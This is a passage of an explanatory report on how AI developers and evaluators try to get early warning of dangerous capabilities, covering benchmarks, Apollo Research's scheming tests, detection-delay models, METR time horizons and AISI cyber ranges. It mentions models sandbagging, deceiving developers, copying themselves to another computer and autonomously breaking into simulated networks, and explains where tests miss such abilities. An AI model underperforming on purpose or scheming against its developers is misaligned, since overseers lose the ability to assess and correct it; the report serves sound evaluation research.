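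In these experiments, *n* is the number of queries to a fixed model, so a forecast for a million queries describes what today's model may do when more people use it. It does not predict what the next model will be able to do. Hu and colleagues fitted their line to PassUntil results across model sizes, but Jones and colleagues' line has to be fitted again for each new model, because further training can change the probability for every query. Jones and colleagues did not try to predict how the line would move from one model to the next. Even if it moved steadily, the cause would be unclear, because a model gives more harmful answers both when it knows more and when it refuses less.

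## What safety evaluators rely on for early warning

AI companies need to know during development whether a new model will require stronger safeguards. Several have published frontier safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous without such safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members of this industry group test for these abilities. It names six frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When testers find a listed ability, some frameworks directly require safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

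### Cheap signs and expensive tests

Developers usually start by comparing a new model with an older one on general benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model they already consider safe, they can often stop there. Otherwise, they may test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. The most realistic tests simulate much of an attack. For instance, they may measure how much the model's help improves novices' performance on safe substitutes for dangerous lab work. Benchmark comparisons take days, and bottleneck tests take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

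To decide which models need the slower tests, some developers watch cheaper signs, which the Forum calls leading indicators.

| Sign | How developers use it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Smaller models skip full testing, unless they have a specialty such as biological data | Full testing of larger models |
| Benchmark scores and perplexity during training | Some developers compare them with the pattern of earlier models | Closer testing, then tighter security if the concern remains |
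| Partial credit and tests of component skills | Some developers have begun to explore them | Possibly an earlier hint of progress on hard tasks |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Developers can measure perplexity on biology texts before a model can answer exam questions. But a drop from 10 to 9 may reflect a better understanding of biology or only more familiarity with the phrasing of journal articles. Developers have no fixed alarm level and look instead for a large departure from the historical pattern. The Forum accepts that nobody can yet reliably predict what a benchmark gain means for real-world ability, and it lists interpretability among the advances that could improve future testing.

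Unexpectedly low scores can also lead to more testing, because the evaluators may have set up the test badly (weak elicitation) or the model may be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). Either problem can flatten any curve based on a model's behavior, including one with graded scores.

### Precursor tests for scheming

Developers also test for precursors, simpler skills that a dangerous ability seems to require. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote precursor tests for scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines people to pursue a goal they don't share. It published direct tests for scheming in December 2024. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks how well the precursor tests worked by comparing the results of 22 models on both sets, with 100 runs of every test for each model.

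The precursor tests measured whether a model could reason about itself and about what other people know. In one, the model had to send an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambled the word, so the model had to notice this and change the filter. In another, it had to order supplies for a party without letting the user find out their baby's sex. The direct tests gave a model a goal that conflicted with its developers' and recorded whether it acted deceptively or subversively, for instance by copying itself to another computer. All the tests came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

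The precursors can work as an alarm only if a rule such as "no model that scores below 30% on the precursors scores above 10% on scheming" holds reliably. Apollo Research tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few scheming models, but often because the rule was almost trivially true, for example with the scheming threshold at 85%. Predicting scheming scores from precursor scores with a straight line also worked poorly. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Even very capable models often scored zero on the hard version of the filter test because they did not consider that something was changing their output, so the test was harder than the ability it was supposed to precede.

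The precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a measure of general capability, compared with 0.41 for the scheming scores. Squaring these figures suggests that general capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores but only a sixth in scheming scores. The precursor tests may therefore have mostly measured general capability.

The direct tests are imperfect too. A model that can scheme but isn't inclined to will score low on them, so the precursors may have predicted the ability better than the scores suggest. The study also compares finished models, so it can't measure lead time. Apollo Research calls the study a small, less rigorous piece of evidence, but considers the reliability it found clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions. It recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. If every model still fails the direct test, evaluators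 have to rely on something like the milestone estimates described earlier.

### How insensitive tests delay the alarm

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculated how long a danger could go unnoticed. They place all dangers on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. The test sensitivity *r*(*u*) is the rate at which tests detect an ability at level *u*. If a model has reached level *y*, and *y*\* is the threshold at which developers want to act, the chance that every test has missed the crossing is

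P(missed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

With a constant sensitivity of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the chance that evaluators have missed the crossing is 61% when the model reaches level 6, 37% at level 7 and 8% at level 10. Bova and colleagues compare these results with those for tests that are four times as sensitive, and for tests whose sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because evaluators have not built enough hard tests.

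| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Crossing still missed at level 10 | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | less than 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 levels |

The average delay in the last column can be misleading. When the less sensitive tests also lose most of their power above level 6, the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.3 levels, even though the chance of missing the danger rises fivefold. The average includes only detected crossings, and with few working tests at high levels, most detections happen early. Evaluators who reviewed only the dangers they had caught would wrongly think they were detecting them faster.

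Concentrating tests on the most extreme dangers can delay detection. If the sensitive tests start only at level 6, the expected delay grows by about one level, because the tests are unlikely to detect a model between levels 5 and 6. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to what models can do now and tests for more severe dangers.

The length of a delay in months depends on how fast AI progresses. If models gain one level every two months, a delay of 1.5 levels lasts three months. Testing at intervals adds to the delay. If evaluators test every three months, a sign that becomes detectable at a random moment goes unnoticed for another six weeks on average.

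The numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that tests never give false alarms and that evaluators can rank tests by the danger they detect. Apollo Research's filter test is a reason to doubt that evaluators can always do this.

### METR's time horizon

Instead of relying on one very hard task, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests each model on many tasks of different lengths. It measures length by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Researchers run the model six times on each task, then fit a logistic curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. In its usual form, the curve is

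P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

With β = 1 and a horizon of 2 hours, a model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles, those figures rise to 89% and 33%, and the predicted success rate on 32-hour tasks rises from 6% to 11%. The horizon can therefore rise with progress on shorter tasks while the model still fails most of the long ones. The percentages are averages over tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

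Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgment, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about abilities that a program can't score.

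Forecasts of the time horizon have been hard to check, even though its smooth trend makes forecasting look easy. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, since the model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks. The 27 hours reported in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it can't settle which view was right.

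Estimates of the growth rate are more stable than estimates of the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would make an alarm set at a particular horizon go off more than four months early or late.

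The estimated growth rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

Time-horizon estimates also have a version of the metric problem that Schaeffer and colleagues raised about benchmark jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, required a much larger improvement. Leading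 models are now far past this flat region, so it mainly affects how people interpret the earlier part of the trend.

### A cyber range that fell at the first test

Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that evaluators let a model attack. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest, which has stronger security and no planted way in.

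In the cyber test described in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. At 95% confidence, 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be a very large jump from GPT-5.6 Sol. The conditions favored the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

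GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show how far it got. Evaluators could look for gradual progress by counting the steps that it and earlier models completed, but this may be harder on Zero Energy than on a range with a planned route, because different attacks can involve different steps. The number of machines a model controlled might be a better measure.

Step counts would also have needed to come early enough to serve as a warning. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, while GPT-6 came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 scored low on ARC-AGI-3. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The sensitive tests for this level of danger, in Bova and colleagues' terms, weren't ready until models had already passed that level.

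The two successful models both reached a 100% success rate but still differed in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability by the time it released the model in November, and AISI's results supported this rating for both Astra models. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 but published the results on December 1, after the model's release.

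### When low risk depends on limited ability

Evaluators can also miss progress when models reach the top of a test. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research.

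Outside evaluators then depend more on the company. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an employee interview, among other things), along with trends from earlier models. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR later judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and one test of speeding up the training of a small language model.

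Evaluators can remain uncertain even with access to a company's private data. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive private data about the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It published this conclusion on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an update to the threshold among the changes to company policy. Revising a threshold may be sensible as understanding improves, but it makes it harder to check afterwards whether the warning came on time.

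In October, METR published a separate review of whether misaligned models, those with goals their developers did not intend, could cause catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

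An undetected gain in ability would therefore weaken the main reason for thinking the risk is low. Anthropic lists two such possibilities among the limitations of its assessment: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale.
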